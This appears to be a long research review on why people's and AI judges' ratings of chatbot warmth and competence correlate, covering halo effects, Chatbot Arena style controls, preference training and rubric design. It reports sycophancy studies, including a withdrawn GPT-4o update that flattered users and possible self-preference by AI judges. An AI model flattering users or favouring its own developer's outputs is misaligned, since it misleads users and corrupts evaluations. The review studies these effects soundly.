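### Overlapping words and liking

Ratings can also correlate because the words on the questionnaire overlap in meaning. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "punctual" and "reliable". Both words partly describe whether someone arrives on time, so the ratings will correlate even if punctual people are no more reliable in other ways.

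The usual definitions of warmth and competence count trustworthiness as part of warmth. When researchers apply these definitions to chatbots, accurate answers can therefore raise a warmth score without making the chatbot any friendlier.

Liking someone can also lead raters to mix up warmth and competence. Most personality words also praise or criticise, and people use more of the praising ones for those they like. In one study that Leising and colleagues describe, people rated themselves on sets of four words such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". The first two words describe similar behaviour, and so do the last two. But the strongest pattern was that people who rated themselves high on one flattering word, such as "assertive", tended to rate themselves high on others, such as "modest", even when the words had nearly opposite meanings.

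In the model that Leising and colleagues use, each source adds the product of its effects on the two ratings, provided the sources are unrelated and everything has variance 1. Suppose correct answers affect a trustworthiness rating and a competence rating by 0.6 each, and liking affects them by 0.5 and 0.7. The ratings then correlate at

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.71.

About half of the correlation between raters' warmth and competence scores comes from correct answers, which "warm" and "competent" both partly describe, and the other half comes from how much raters like the chatbot. Both effects could occur even if competent chatbots were no friendlier than others.

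One remedy is to have one person rate warmth and another rate competence. In an analysis of 45 samples that Leising and colleagues cite, ratings of different personality traits correlated at 0.16 when they came from the same acquaintance, but only at 0.03 to 0.04 when they came from different people. Most of the correlation therefore depended on having the same rater. But using separate raters doesn't remove the overlap in meaning between the traits, or the effect of both raters liking the subject.

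More neutral wording also helps. In another study, researchers rephrased personality items to be less flattering or critical, and the share of variance in total scores due to one general factor fell from 0.53 to 0.27. Later work found no significant loss in how well the items predicted other outcomes.

### Changing a chatbot's warmth and competence

It is hard to know how warm or competent the people being rated in these studies really are. Researchers have more control over a chatbot, because they can change its instructions. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's instructions across more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people, most of them young adults.

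Each person talked to Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers told the model to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of warmth and, separately, of competence. Everyone in this group had two interactions with each of the nine combinations and then rated that combination on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when an instruction went from minimal to maximal.

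| Rating | More competence | More warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +3.02 | +0.53 |
| Trust | +2.31 | +0.60 |
| Perceived competence | +2.97 | +0.40 |
| Perceived warmth | +0.86 | +2.83 |
| Human-likeness | no significant effect | +1.31 |

Competence had by far the larger effect on usefulness and trust. Each instruction moved its own quality by almost three points, so the difference isn't due to a stronger competence instruction. Most of the gain came from moving from the minimal to the medium level. Going from medium to maximal competence added only 0.45 points to usefulness, and the same step in warmth added nothing. Both qualities may therefore matter much less than the table suggests among chatbots that are all reasonably good.

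The other 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that differed in two kinds of empathy. More cognitive empathy, which means understanding the user's point of view, raised usefulness ratings by 0.87 points and trust ratings by 0.50. Affective empathy, which means seeming to share the user's feelings, had no significant effect on either.

Instructions to be more competent also raised warmth ratings, about twice as much as instructions to be warmer raised competence ratings. The nine versions combined every level of warmth with every level of competence, so the two instructions were uncorrelated. But if the reported effects add together, the nine versions' average warmth and competence ratings correlate at about 0.47. A researcher who saw only the ratings might conclude that competent chatbots tend to be warm.

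This 0.47 may not all be rater error. A model told to show minimal competence may write vague or dismissive replies, which really are less kind. The prompt also described warmth as including trustworthiness and sincerity, so Gemini may have written more careful replies when told to be warm. Kadambi and colleagues don't report any measure of the replies that was independent of the participants, so it is unclear how much of the spillover was already in the text.

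The ratings also show no sign of compensation, even though participants, as in the second face study, rated both qualities for each version before moving on to the next. The most likely reason is that they had real replies to judge.

Raters can separate warmth from competence to some extent. *Watching AI Think* (2026) reports an experiment on chatbots that show users their "thinking". Emotionally supportive thinking raised the average warmth rating to 4.71, compared with 4.01 when the chatbot showed no thinking, but competence ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions. However, a small spillover like the 0.40 points in the table could easily have gone unnoticed.

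### Agreement raises trust in capability

Users' ratings of a chatbot's capability can rise simply because it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers told the sycophantic version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable.

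Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher than that of the non-sycophantic ones. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages, sycophancy raised trust in the model's capability by 6 to 8 per cent and trust in its integrity by 6 to 9 per cent. The two rose by about the same amount, even though taking the user's side is not evidence of capability, especially when most outsiders think the user was wrong. This is what we would expect if sycophancy improved participants' general impression of the model.

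The study compared approving and disapproving replies, with no neutral ones. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from participants marking down a model that criticised them, rather than rewarding one that praised them.

One of the experiments also varied tone, giving half of its 804 participants a warm, human-like reply and half a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on perceived quality, trust in the model's capability or willingness to use it again. The only difference was that sycophancy had a smaller effect on trust in the model's integrity when the reply was warm. Participants therefore rewarded agreement rather than friendliness. The experiment could have missed an effect of tone smaller than about a third of a point on the seven-point scale, but its results are still a good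 reason not to treat every finding about sycophancy as a finding about warmth.

Cheng and colleagues isolated rater error more directly by showing all 801 participants replies written by AI but telling some of them that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher, and trusted the author's capability 0.56 points more and the author's integrity 1.09 points more. Since the replies were the same, the label must have caused the differences. A well-known model's name could have a similar effect.

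### Style and tone in Chatbot Arena

People's choices between AI systems depend on more than performance. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), people played games with artificial partners. Perceived warmth and competence helped predict which partners people preferred, even after the researchers controlled for the score.

Chatbot Arena, whose votes Hernandez and Chekili used, estimates a strength for each model from those votes and has tried to measure how much style affects them. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style to the calculation. The probability that model A beats model B is then

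P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + gz)),

where a and b are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and g is how much voters reward that style. For length, z is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. If A writes 300 words and B writes 100, then z = 0.5. With g = 1, an invented value, A would win 62 per cent of the votes even if the models were equally strong. The regression estimates g and all the strengths together, so a model no longer gets credit for wins that its length explains.

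Li and colleagues controlled for response length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect. With these controls, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Arena, the organisation behind the site, later added emoji count and tone to the controls in its regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. "Positive" meant friendly, supportive, pleasant and slightly cheerful, which is close to warmth. With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose. A positive tone still helped answers win votes when the regression left out formatting.

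Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. But the answers came from different models. Arena notes that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than older ones, so some of the very positive answers may have won because a newer, better model wrote them. The regression is more informative because it estimates each model's strength separately.

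It still can't show that voters mistake warmth for quality. Arena warns that a positive tone may go with better answers, and Li and colleagues make the same point about length, since an answer that explains its reasoning is both longer and often better. If a model is more cheerful on questions it can answer well, the regression will attribute some of the success of its good answers to cheerfulness, and the controls will lower its ranking too much. But the ranking may also still partly reward warmth, because five broad categories can't capture everything that makes an answer seem warm.

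Cheng and colleagues avoided the first problem by assigning tone at random, and found that it had no significant effect on perceived quality. Both results could be right. Arena's voters see two answers side by side, which makes a difference in tone obvious, while each participant in Cheng and colleagues' study judged only one. Arena's voters also ask about many topics, not only personal conflicts.

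*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examined which traits go with winning votes in Arena data. An AI model marked which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, and the researchers compared these marks with the votes on a scale from −1 to 1. Clearer structure scored 0.17, greater length 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and more confident statements 0.10, while admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. Voters thus seem to reward assertiveness as well as accuracy. Friendliness isn't among the five most rewarded traits, so if voters do reward warmth, other features probably matter more.

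Expertise reduces the preference for length but doesn't remove it. In a different set of ratings, the scores for length were 0.30 and 0.32 for two groups of expert raters and 0.37 for both groups of non-experts.

### How a rater's preference becomes a model's trait

The errors described so far affect only the scores, but developers also use human ratings for training. They usually ask people to choose between pairs of replies, train a separate reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people choose warm replies because they mistake warmth for helpfulness, the reward model learns to score warmth highly, and the language model actually becomes warmer.

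Most of the research on this question concerns agreement with users, not warmth. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier work in which people tended to prefer replies that matched a user's views. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of this tendency in three large collections of human choices, using an AI grader to score how much each reply agreed with the user.

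| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for agreeable replies is weak, and in Community Alignment it almost disappears. Much of it is also reasonable. In Chatbot Arena, for example, preferred replies were more agreeable when the user's factual claim was valid, and agreeing with a valid claim is correct. The worrying result is that when Arena users made unjustified claims about morality or relationships, the preferred reply was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment the margin was −2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.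 What raters reward depends on who they are, which examples they see and what the researchers ask them to judge.

A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a behaviour becomes more common if it is over-represented among high-reward replies. They apply this to sycophancy, but the result holds for any measurable feature of a reply, including warmth.

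In the simplest case, every reply with the feature has a reward that is higher by d, and nothing else affects the reward. If a share p of the model's replies had the feature before training, the share afterwards is

p′ = p·e^(kd) / (p·e^(kd) + 1 − p),

where k is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59 per cent of the time in the Arena data. In the standard model of such choices, this corresponds to d = ln(28.4/19.8), or about 0.36. If half of a model's replies are agreeable before training, the share rises to 59 per cent with k = 1 and to 86 per cent with k = 5. This assumes that agreeableness is the only reason for the difference in votes, which is unlikely, but it shows how training can magnify a modest preference.

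The effect also depends on how much the model's replies varied before training. If a model accepts a particular false claim only 1 per cent of the time, the same training with k = 5 raises the share to about 6 per cent. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify when a model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes. Its tone can still vary, because it can state a fact it is certain of warmly or coldly. Preference training could therefore make a capable model much warmer while hardly changing how often it accepts false claims, at least on subjects it knows well.

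In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested. They measured agreement with false beliefs, so applying their findings to warmth is an inference.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Findeis and colleagues say the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too much. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. If that is right, users' immediate approval changed how the model behaved, and not only how people rated it. But this was a single update, not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much of the change those signals caused.

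Raters who mistake a friendly answer for a better one could also create a real correlation between capability and warmth. Suppose the developers with the most money train the most capable models and also do the most preference training. If raters reward warmth, those models will end up warmer than the rest. The correlation would then show up even if warmth were measured with a text statistic that doesn't rely on raters' impressions.

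## Do AI judges and their rubrics create the correlation?

AI judges can create a correlation between two scores, especially when they give both in the same reply. It is less clear how much this contributes to the correlation between capability and warmth, because most of the evidence concerns judges of essays, reports and factual answers. Studies of warmth and empathy mostly check whether a judge agrees with people, but a judge can do so and still let one quality influence its score for another.

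### Several scores in one reply

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between rubrics that ask for one overall mark, a separate score for each quality, or answers to yes-or-no questions. To get separate scores, a researcher can put the whole rubric and the text into one prompt and ask for all the scores. Because the judge is a language model, it writes the scores one after another, and each depends on everything before it, including the earlier scores.

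Something the judge picks up from the text, such as fluent phrasing, can therefore affect every score, and a high first score can make a high second score more likely. If the researcher asks about each quality in a separate call, the judge can't see its other scores, but fluent phrasing can still affect all of them because the same model reads the same text.

The problem is greatest when one judge scores both qualities, as with insight and demonstrated empathy in EQ-Bench 3. Scoring capability with an answer key reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a capable AI judge scoring warmth will often notice whether an answer is right, as a medical specialist would.

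### What remains after essay quality

The most detailed measurements of this spillover come from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges mark 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. The rubric for the Portuguese essays has five scores, and each judge gave all five in one short reply, with no room to reason first. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

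For individual judges, the five scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 on average. The human scores for the same essays correlated at 0.64. Students who write well tend to do well on all five scores, so even a perfect judge with no halo effect would produce a high correlation.

To remove this effect, Sunkavalli used a Rasch model, a standard tool in exam research. It describes how likely an essay is to receive score category k rather than the one below:

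log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ.

Here θ is the essay's quality, α is the judge's severity, and δ is the difficulty of the competency (the rubric's name for each of its five qualities). Each judge marked every essay three times, and ρ allows for differences between these rounds. The term τₖ is the difficulty of the step up to category k.

The model gives an expected score for each essay, judge and competency. The residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the spread that the model predicts. To see whether a judge that marks an essay higher than expected on one competency also does so on the others, Sunkavalli correlated the residuals for each pair of competencies and averaged the correlations for each judge. These averages ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the 12 judges, with a mean of 0.264.

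A simplified version shows why the raw and residual figures differ so much. Suppose each score is the sum of four unrelated parts: the essay's overall quality (with variance q), an impression that all the judges share (g), an impression peculiar to one judge (h), and everything specific to one competency, including noise (e). With a large panel of judges,

- raw correlation = (q + g + h) / (q + g + h + e)
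- residual correlation = h / (h + e).

If q = 1.5, e = 1 and there are no impressions, the raw correlation is 0.60 even though the judge has made no halo error. If g = 0.5 and h = 0.35, the raw correlation rises to 0.70 and the residual correlation is 0.26, about the same as Sunkavalli's mean. But the two impressions alone would produce a correlation of 0.46. The residual misses g because, when every judge likes an essay for the same irrelevant reason, the Rasch model counts their liking as part of the essay's quality.

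The residual can also be too high. The model gives each essay a single level of quality, so if some students are good at two related competencies and weak at the rest, that real pattern stays in the residuals and looks like halo. The figure of 0.264 could therefore overstate or understate judge error.

A small experiment avoids much of this difficulty. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges mark 125 essays again, with a separate call for each competency. The residual correlation fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays and judges were the same, so real patterns in the students' writing can't explain the drop. In the simplified formula with e = 1, h falls from 0.45 to 0.19. So roughly half of the measured halo came from asking for all the scores at once. This test was not part of the original plan, and it didn't include the more expensive judges.

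Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also had AI judges score one criterion at a time in their main runs. They cite research on halo effects in human raters and related effects in AI judges, including *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer et al., 2025). Their main conclusions held when they repeated the runs with the whole rubric in one call. But those conclusions are about accuracy, cost and speed, and a judge's scores can become more correlated with one another while their average accuracy hardly changes.

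### Are AI judges worse than people?

Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that AI judges might show more halo than trained human raters, but the AI judges had marked Portuguese essays and the people had marked English ones. A later check gave AI judges and human raters the same essays and rubrics. The table shows residual correlations for two sets of English essays. In the last column, the statistical model includes only the two people who marked each set. In the other columns, it also includes eleven of the twelve AI judges, as one had become unavailable.

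| Essays | AI judges, range and median | Two human raters, with AI judges in the model | Human raters alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.26 |

In both sets, the human rater with more halo showed at least as much as any AI judge. But adding the AI judges to the statistical model sharply raised the human raters' halo figures, even though their scores were the same. This is probably because the eleven AI judges outnumber the two people and so have more influence on the estimate of each essay's quality. An impression shared by the AI judges then counts as quality, while one shared by the people counts as halo.

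If so, the matched comparison is biased in the AI judges' favour. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, and adds that the check might never have been run if the planned comparison had failed. The results neither show that AI judges are worse than people nor give any reason to think that AI judges are free of halo.

### Correlated criteria without an AI judge

A rubric can produce correlated scores whether people or AI judges apply it. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three AI research agents, which search for sources and write reports, on 70 consulting tasks. Former management consultants scored the 210 attempts from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format. Although an expert had revised the rubric to stop the criteria overlapping, scores on different criteria correlated at about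 0.60 on average, from 0.45 for data integrity and format to 0.74 for data integrity and execution.

One consultant gave all five scores for each attempt, so a general impression could have affected them. But some of the correlation comes from the attempts themselves. OpenAI's agent received seven zeros on each criterion, and only seven of its attempts received any zeros, so those seven must have scored zero on all five criteria. If an agent crashes before writing a report, the data, the analysis and the format are all bad, and five low scores are correct.

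A few total failures can make two unrelated criteria look correlated. Suppose a tenth of attempts produce no report and score zero on both criteria, while the rest average 2 on each, with a variance of 0.5 and no correlation between the two. Across all attempts, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36 and each variance is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.81, so the correlation is 0.44.

The average rubric score also correlated at 0.80 with the share of pass-or-fail checks that an attempt passed. These checks, about 15 per task on average, covered specific requirements, which leave less room for a general impression than a score for rigour does. The experts seem to have graded the checks too, so the two measures aren't fully independent. Even so, the correlation that Asthana and colleagues found is probably mostly real, with an unknown amount due to the halo effect.

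The same could happen in a test of warmth. If a weak model sometimes returns an empty or garbled reply, that reply will fail on accuracy and seem cold. Models that return more of these replies will score lower on both, so the two scores will be positively correlated across models even if the models' complete replies are equally warm.

### From single replies to whole models

The correlations for essays and consulting reports are calculated from scores of individual texts. A between-model correlation uses each model's average score over many replies, and averaging removes some kinds of halo effect.

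Suppose that a judge's impression of a reply has two parts. One depends on the model's usual style and has variance s, while the other changes from reply to reply and has variance t. Averaged over n replies, the variance of the impression is

v = s + t/n,

and the false correlation between two unrelated qualities is v / (1 + v), as before. If s = 0, t = 1 and n = 45, the number of scenarios in EQ-Bench 3, the false correlation is only 0.02. If a quarter of the variance belongs to the model's style, so that s = 0.25 and t = 0.75, the false correlation is 0.21, and adding more scenarios would hardly reduce it.

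A residual correlation of 0.264 between essay scores therefore can't be applied directly to a leaderboard. The important question there is whether the judge consistently likes the way a particular model writes, and essays by different students can't answer it because no student in the audit is equivalent to a model with a recognisable style. Asthana and colleagues compared only three models, far too few to estimate a correlation. Their criteria correlated across attempts but still ranked two of the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on data integrity, at 1.23 against 1.63, but slightly higher on format, at 1.74 against 1.67.

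### Adding judges and changing their instructions

EQ-Bench 4 uses a panel of three judges, which can reduce the influence of any one judge's tastes, but only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with judgments on chatbot replies, essays and other texts that people had also rated. Their judges were three language models and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers rather than text.

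On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. For the AI assistants' replies in HelpSteer2, their agreement was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Noise in the human labels, or a shared habit of marking low, could explain some of this gap. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0 per cent of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent. These repeated mistakes suggest that AI judges from different companies are much less independent than they appear.

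If three judges each have an impression with v = 1 and their impressions are independent, averaging their scores reduces the false correlation from 0.50 to 0.25. If the impressions correlate at 0.8, the average has v = 0.87 and the false correlation falls only to 0.46. A panel therefore helps little when its members share the same tastes. The 0.8 is invented, since Rao and Callison-Burch measured errors, not impressions.

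The choice of judge, scale and instructions also changes scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 120 judges, made by combining ten models, four rating scales and three levels of detail in the instructions. The judges rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity, and the study compared their ratings with those of 10 to 15 people per sentence. On average, a judge's mean rating was 0.11 points away from the human one on a seven-point scale. But changing the scale alone could move a judge's mean toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this effect came from a scale running from −3 to 3, perhaps because the judges took zero to mean "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic".

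In a second task, 60 versions of the judges decided whether 600 answers to very hard questions matched the correct ones. They were right 96.5 per cent of the time on average, though the judges' own majority partly determined which verdicts counted as correct. Judges with similar accuracy differed greatly in the kind of mistake they made. With minimal instructions, 81.3 per cent of errors were wrong answers that the judges accepted, compared with 52.4 per cent with long instructions.

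A shift like this changes a correlation only if it affects some models more than others. If one judge takes a point off every model's warmth score, the correlation with capability stays the same, but it can change if a leaderboard switches judges halfway through. In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points out of 1,000 lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. If each version judged half of the models, and the newer one scored both warmth and competence 0.74 standard deviations lower, the two would correlate at 0.12 even if they were otherwise unrelated. If capability scores came from an answer key instead, and the harsher version judged the warmth of only the newest and most capable models, warmth would appear to fall as capability rose.

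Judges may also favour models from their own developer. In the second task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were almost always to accept wrong ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that this may be a form of self-preference, but the test included no other model's answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may be lenient towards all models. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35 to 37 per cent, so panels help with this kind of error, though less than independent judges would.

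These results don't show how a score for one quality affects another, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges rated sentiment, toxicity and correctness separately. The results on essays, consulting reports and toxicity aren't about warmth either, but it is reasonable to infer that they apply to it, since an AI judge produces a warmth score in the same way as any other score. Design choices could well have a larger effect on warmth scores. They affected toxicity scores more than sentiment scores, and people agreed less about toxicity, which suggests that judges are less stable when a quality is more subjective.

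### Agreement with experts on empathy

AI judges do fairly well at recognising supportive communication. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), experts, crowdworkers and language models annotated 200 real conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They used four sets of criteria from psychology, communication research and language processing. The experts and the models each supplied 3,150 annotations, and the crowdworkers supplied 2,844.

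The models came close to the experts' level of agreement and were more reliable than the crowdworkers. How much the experts agreed depended on how clear and how subjective each criterion was. Kumar and colleagues therefore use expert agreement as the benchmark for the models, which is fairer than expecting a model to match a single "correct" label that experts may disagree on.

These results concern empathic communication, which is close to warmth but also includes skill, such as responding to what the person actually said. They also don't rule out a halo effect. Suppose that two raters both score the same quality with variance 1, share an impression with variance v, and each add independent noise with variance 1. Their ratings correlate at

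(1 + v) / (2 + v),

which is 0.50 without the impression and 0.67 with v = 1. A shared bias therefore makes raters look more reliable. If experts and AI judges both think that a well-informed reply is more caring, they will agree with each other, and the scores will still link warmth to knowledge.

### A warmth score on an empathy test

Shi and colleagues compared several automatic scorers with people's judgments of empathy. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a non-empathetic one of similar length and content, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral one. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5. The scorers then had to pick the more empathetic reply twice, once between the empathetic and non-empathetic replies and once between the empathetic and short ones. The right choice was the reply with the higher median rating from people.

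| Scorer | Everyday questions | Questions with a checkable answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 85% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 85% | 80% |
| Small model trained on empathy ratings | 76% | 83% | 78% |
| SocioT Warmth | 25% | 44% | 31% |

Shi and colleagues trained four models, including the small one, which did as well as GPT-4o overall. GPT-4o might have had an advantage because it had written most of the replies, but Gemini did slightly better without that advantage. Both AI judges were less reliable when the difference in empathy was subtle.

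For questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4o was given the reference answer when it wrote both longer replies, so that they would differ in empathy but not in correctness. The AI judges were also told not to confuse the two. This is a sensible way to test whether a judge recognises empathy, but it can't show whether the judge rates a reply as more empathetic because it is correct, since no pair has two equally empathetic replies, one right and one wrong.

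SocioT Warmth is the text statistic based on GPT-2 that Ibrahim and colleagues used in their warmth-training study. Its 31 per cent is worse than the 50 per cent that guessing would give if there were no ties, so it must have tended to rate the less empathetic reply higher. One reason may be that it gives short texts higher scores, which would often put the short neutral reply ahead. In eight short examples written by Shi and colleagues, "Just OK." scored 0.187, while the longest message of sympathy scored 0.091.

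Length can't be the whole explanation, at least for everyday questions. The score was right in 24.75 per cent of all everyday pairs. If half of those pairs had replies of similar length, the score was right in at most 49.5 per cent of that half, even if it was wrong on all the rest, so it did no better than guessing on replies of similar length. For the questions with checkable answers, the same calculation gives a maximum of 88 per cent, so the score could have done well on such replies.

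The test is not entirely fair to a score built for warmth, which measures roughly whether a text sounds more like a friend than a stranger. A friend may tease someone or answer in three words, and a stranger on a helpline may be deeply empathetic. To find out whether the score measures warmth, researchers would need to ask people which reply is warmer or friendlier. But warmth and empathy overlap, so it would be surprising if a good measure of warmth gave the less empathetic reply a higher score in most pairs.

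The score works better for comparing versions of a model, because a measure that is unreliable for single replies can still detect a consistent change over many. After warm training, the score rose as expected in all three cases, from 0.0094 to 0.0142 for Llama, from 0.0100 to 0.0125 for Qwen3 and from 0.0104 to 0.0143 for DeepSeek-R1. However, Qwen3 scored highest after training with a varied tone.

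The failure on the empathy test matters less for the warmth-training study because human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer. Those replies were also shorter, so part of the increase in their automatic scores could reflect length. Length could be a more serious problem when comparing different models. If more capable models wrote longer replies, they might get lower warmth scores for that reason alone, which would create a negative correlation between capability and warmth.

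Other automatic scores can be inaccurate too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the ratings of two widely used toxicity classifiers were 0.82 and 1.03 points too low on average, while those of the AI judges deviated by an average of 0.16. The small model trained on empathy ratings is more promising, although it could have picked up any halo effect in the human ratings it was trained on.

### Warmth and competence inside the models

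Another way to look for a halo effect is to check whether models represent warmth and competence internally as one quality. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) examined this in three small models, Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B, but it studied how the models represent users, not how they represent other models' replies.

Each model first wrote messages from imaginary users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous" or "caring and unintelligent". Deas and McKeown then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the numbers inside a model as it reads a message. The probes predicted whether the writer was meant to be warm or cold, or competent or incompetent. In the layers where they worked best, they were right about 80 to 90 per cent of the time for warmth and 75 to 85 per cent for competence. People who judged a sample of the messages also largely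 agreed with the intended traits.

When Deas and McKeown applied the probes to 2,000 real user messages, the warmth and competence readings correlated at −0.15, −0.27 and −0.12 in the three models. A strong internal halo would have produced a clear positive correlation. The slight negative correlations look more like the compensation effect, and they might come from real features of the messages, since casual language can seem both friendlier and less competent.

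This result is less surprising because Deas and McKeown trained the probes on examples that combined every warmth trait with every competence trait, so the two were almost unrelated. The probes show that a model's internal numbers contain enough information to tell warmth from competence, but not that the model uses this distinction when it writes a score.

The models' written answers were much less discriminating. When a message was followed by the question "What is your impression of me?", they answered "warm" 96 to 100 per cent of the time, although about half of the messages came from writers who were meant to be cold. They answered "competent" 75 to 100 per cent of the time. When the models described the author of a text in the third person, which is more like an AI judge's task, their answers were more balanced and more often right (62 to 81 per cent for warmth and 60 to 65 per cent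 for competence). Deas and McKeown did not report whether the written answers for warmth and competence were correlated, as a halo effect would predict.

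## Do language models have stable traits that could be correlated?

Language models differ from one another in ways that persist across tasks. The best evidence for this comes from how they write and act, rather than from their answers to personality questionnaires, which mostly reflect a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the question. A model has a level of warmth to correlate with its capability only if its warmth is a trait, meaning a disposition that shows up across different prompts, questions and measurement methods. Research on models' traits rarely measures both warmth and capability. A study of AI agents comes closest, though it had a different aim.

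### Questions worded in both directions

Personality questionnaires ask people how well each statement describes them. Many include forward statements, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Someone who agrees with both probably has a response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the statement says.

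Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this contrast to separate traits from bias. They gave 56 language models a 300-statement questionnaire on the Big Five traits, with each statement rated from 1 to 5, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Each model saw one statement at a time in a new conversation. For each trait, 40 to 60 per cent of the statements were reversed.

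In their equation, the answer to a statement is

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3), θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias, and k is +1 for forward statements and −1 for reversed ones. A respondent with θ = 4 and b = 0.5 would average 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 on forward statements and 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 on reversed ones.

Averaging over many statements removes most of the noise, which leaves

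- average forward answer = θ + b
- average reversed answer = 2m − θ + b.

A higher trait level θ raises the first average and lowers the second, while a higher bias b raises both. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. Their correlation ρ is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in bias. Each average's variance is the variance of θ plus the variance of b, so the share due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

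Among people, ρ ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism. Among models, it ranged from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion. Response bias thus accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models. Five models gave the same number for all 300 statements, but ρ among the remaining models still ranged from +0.55 to +0.74.

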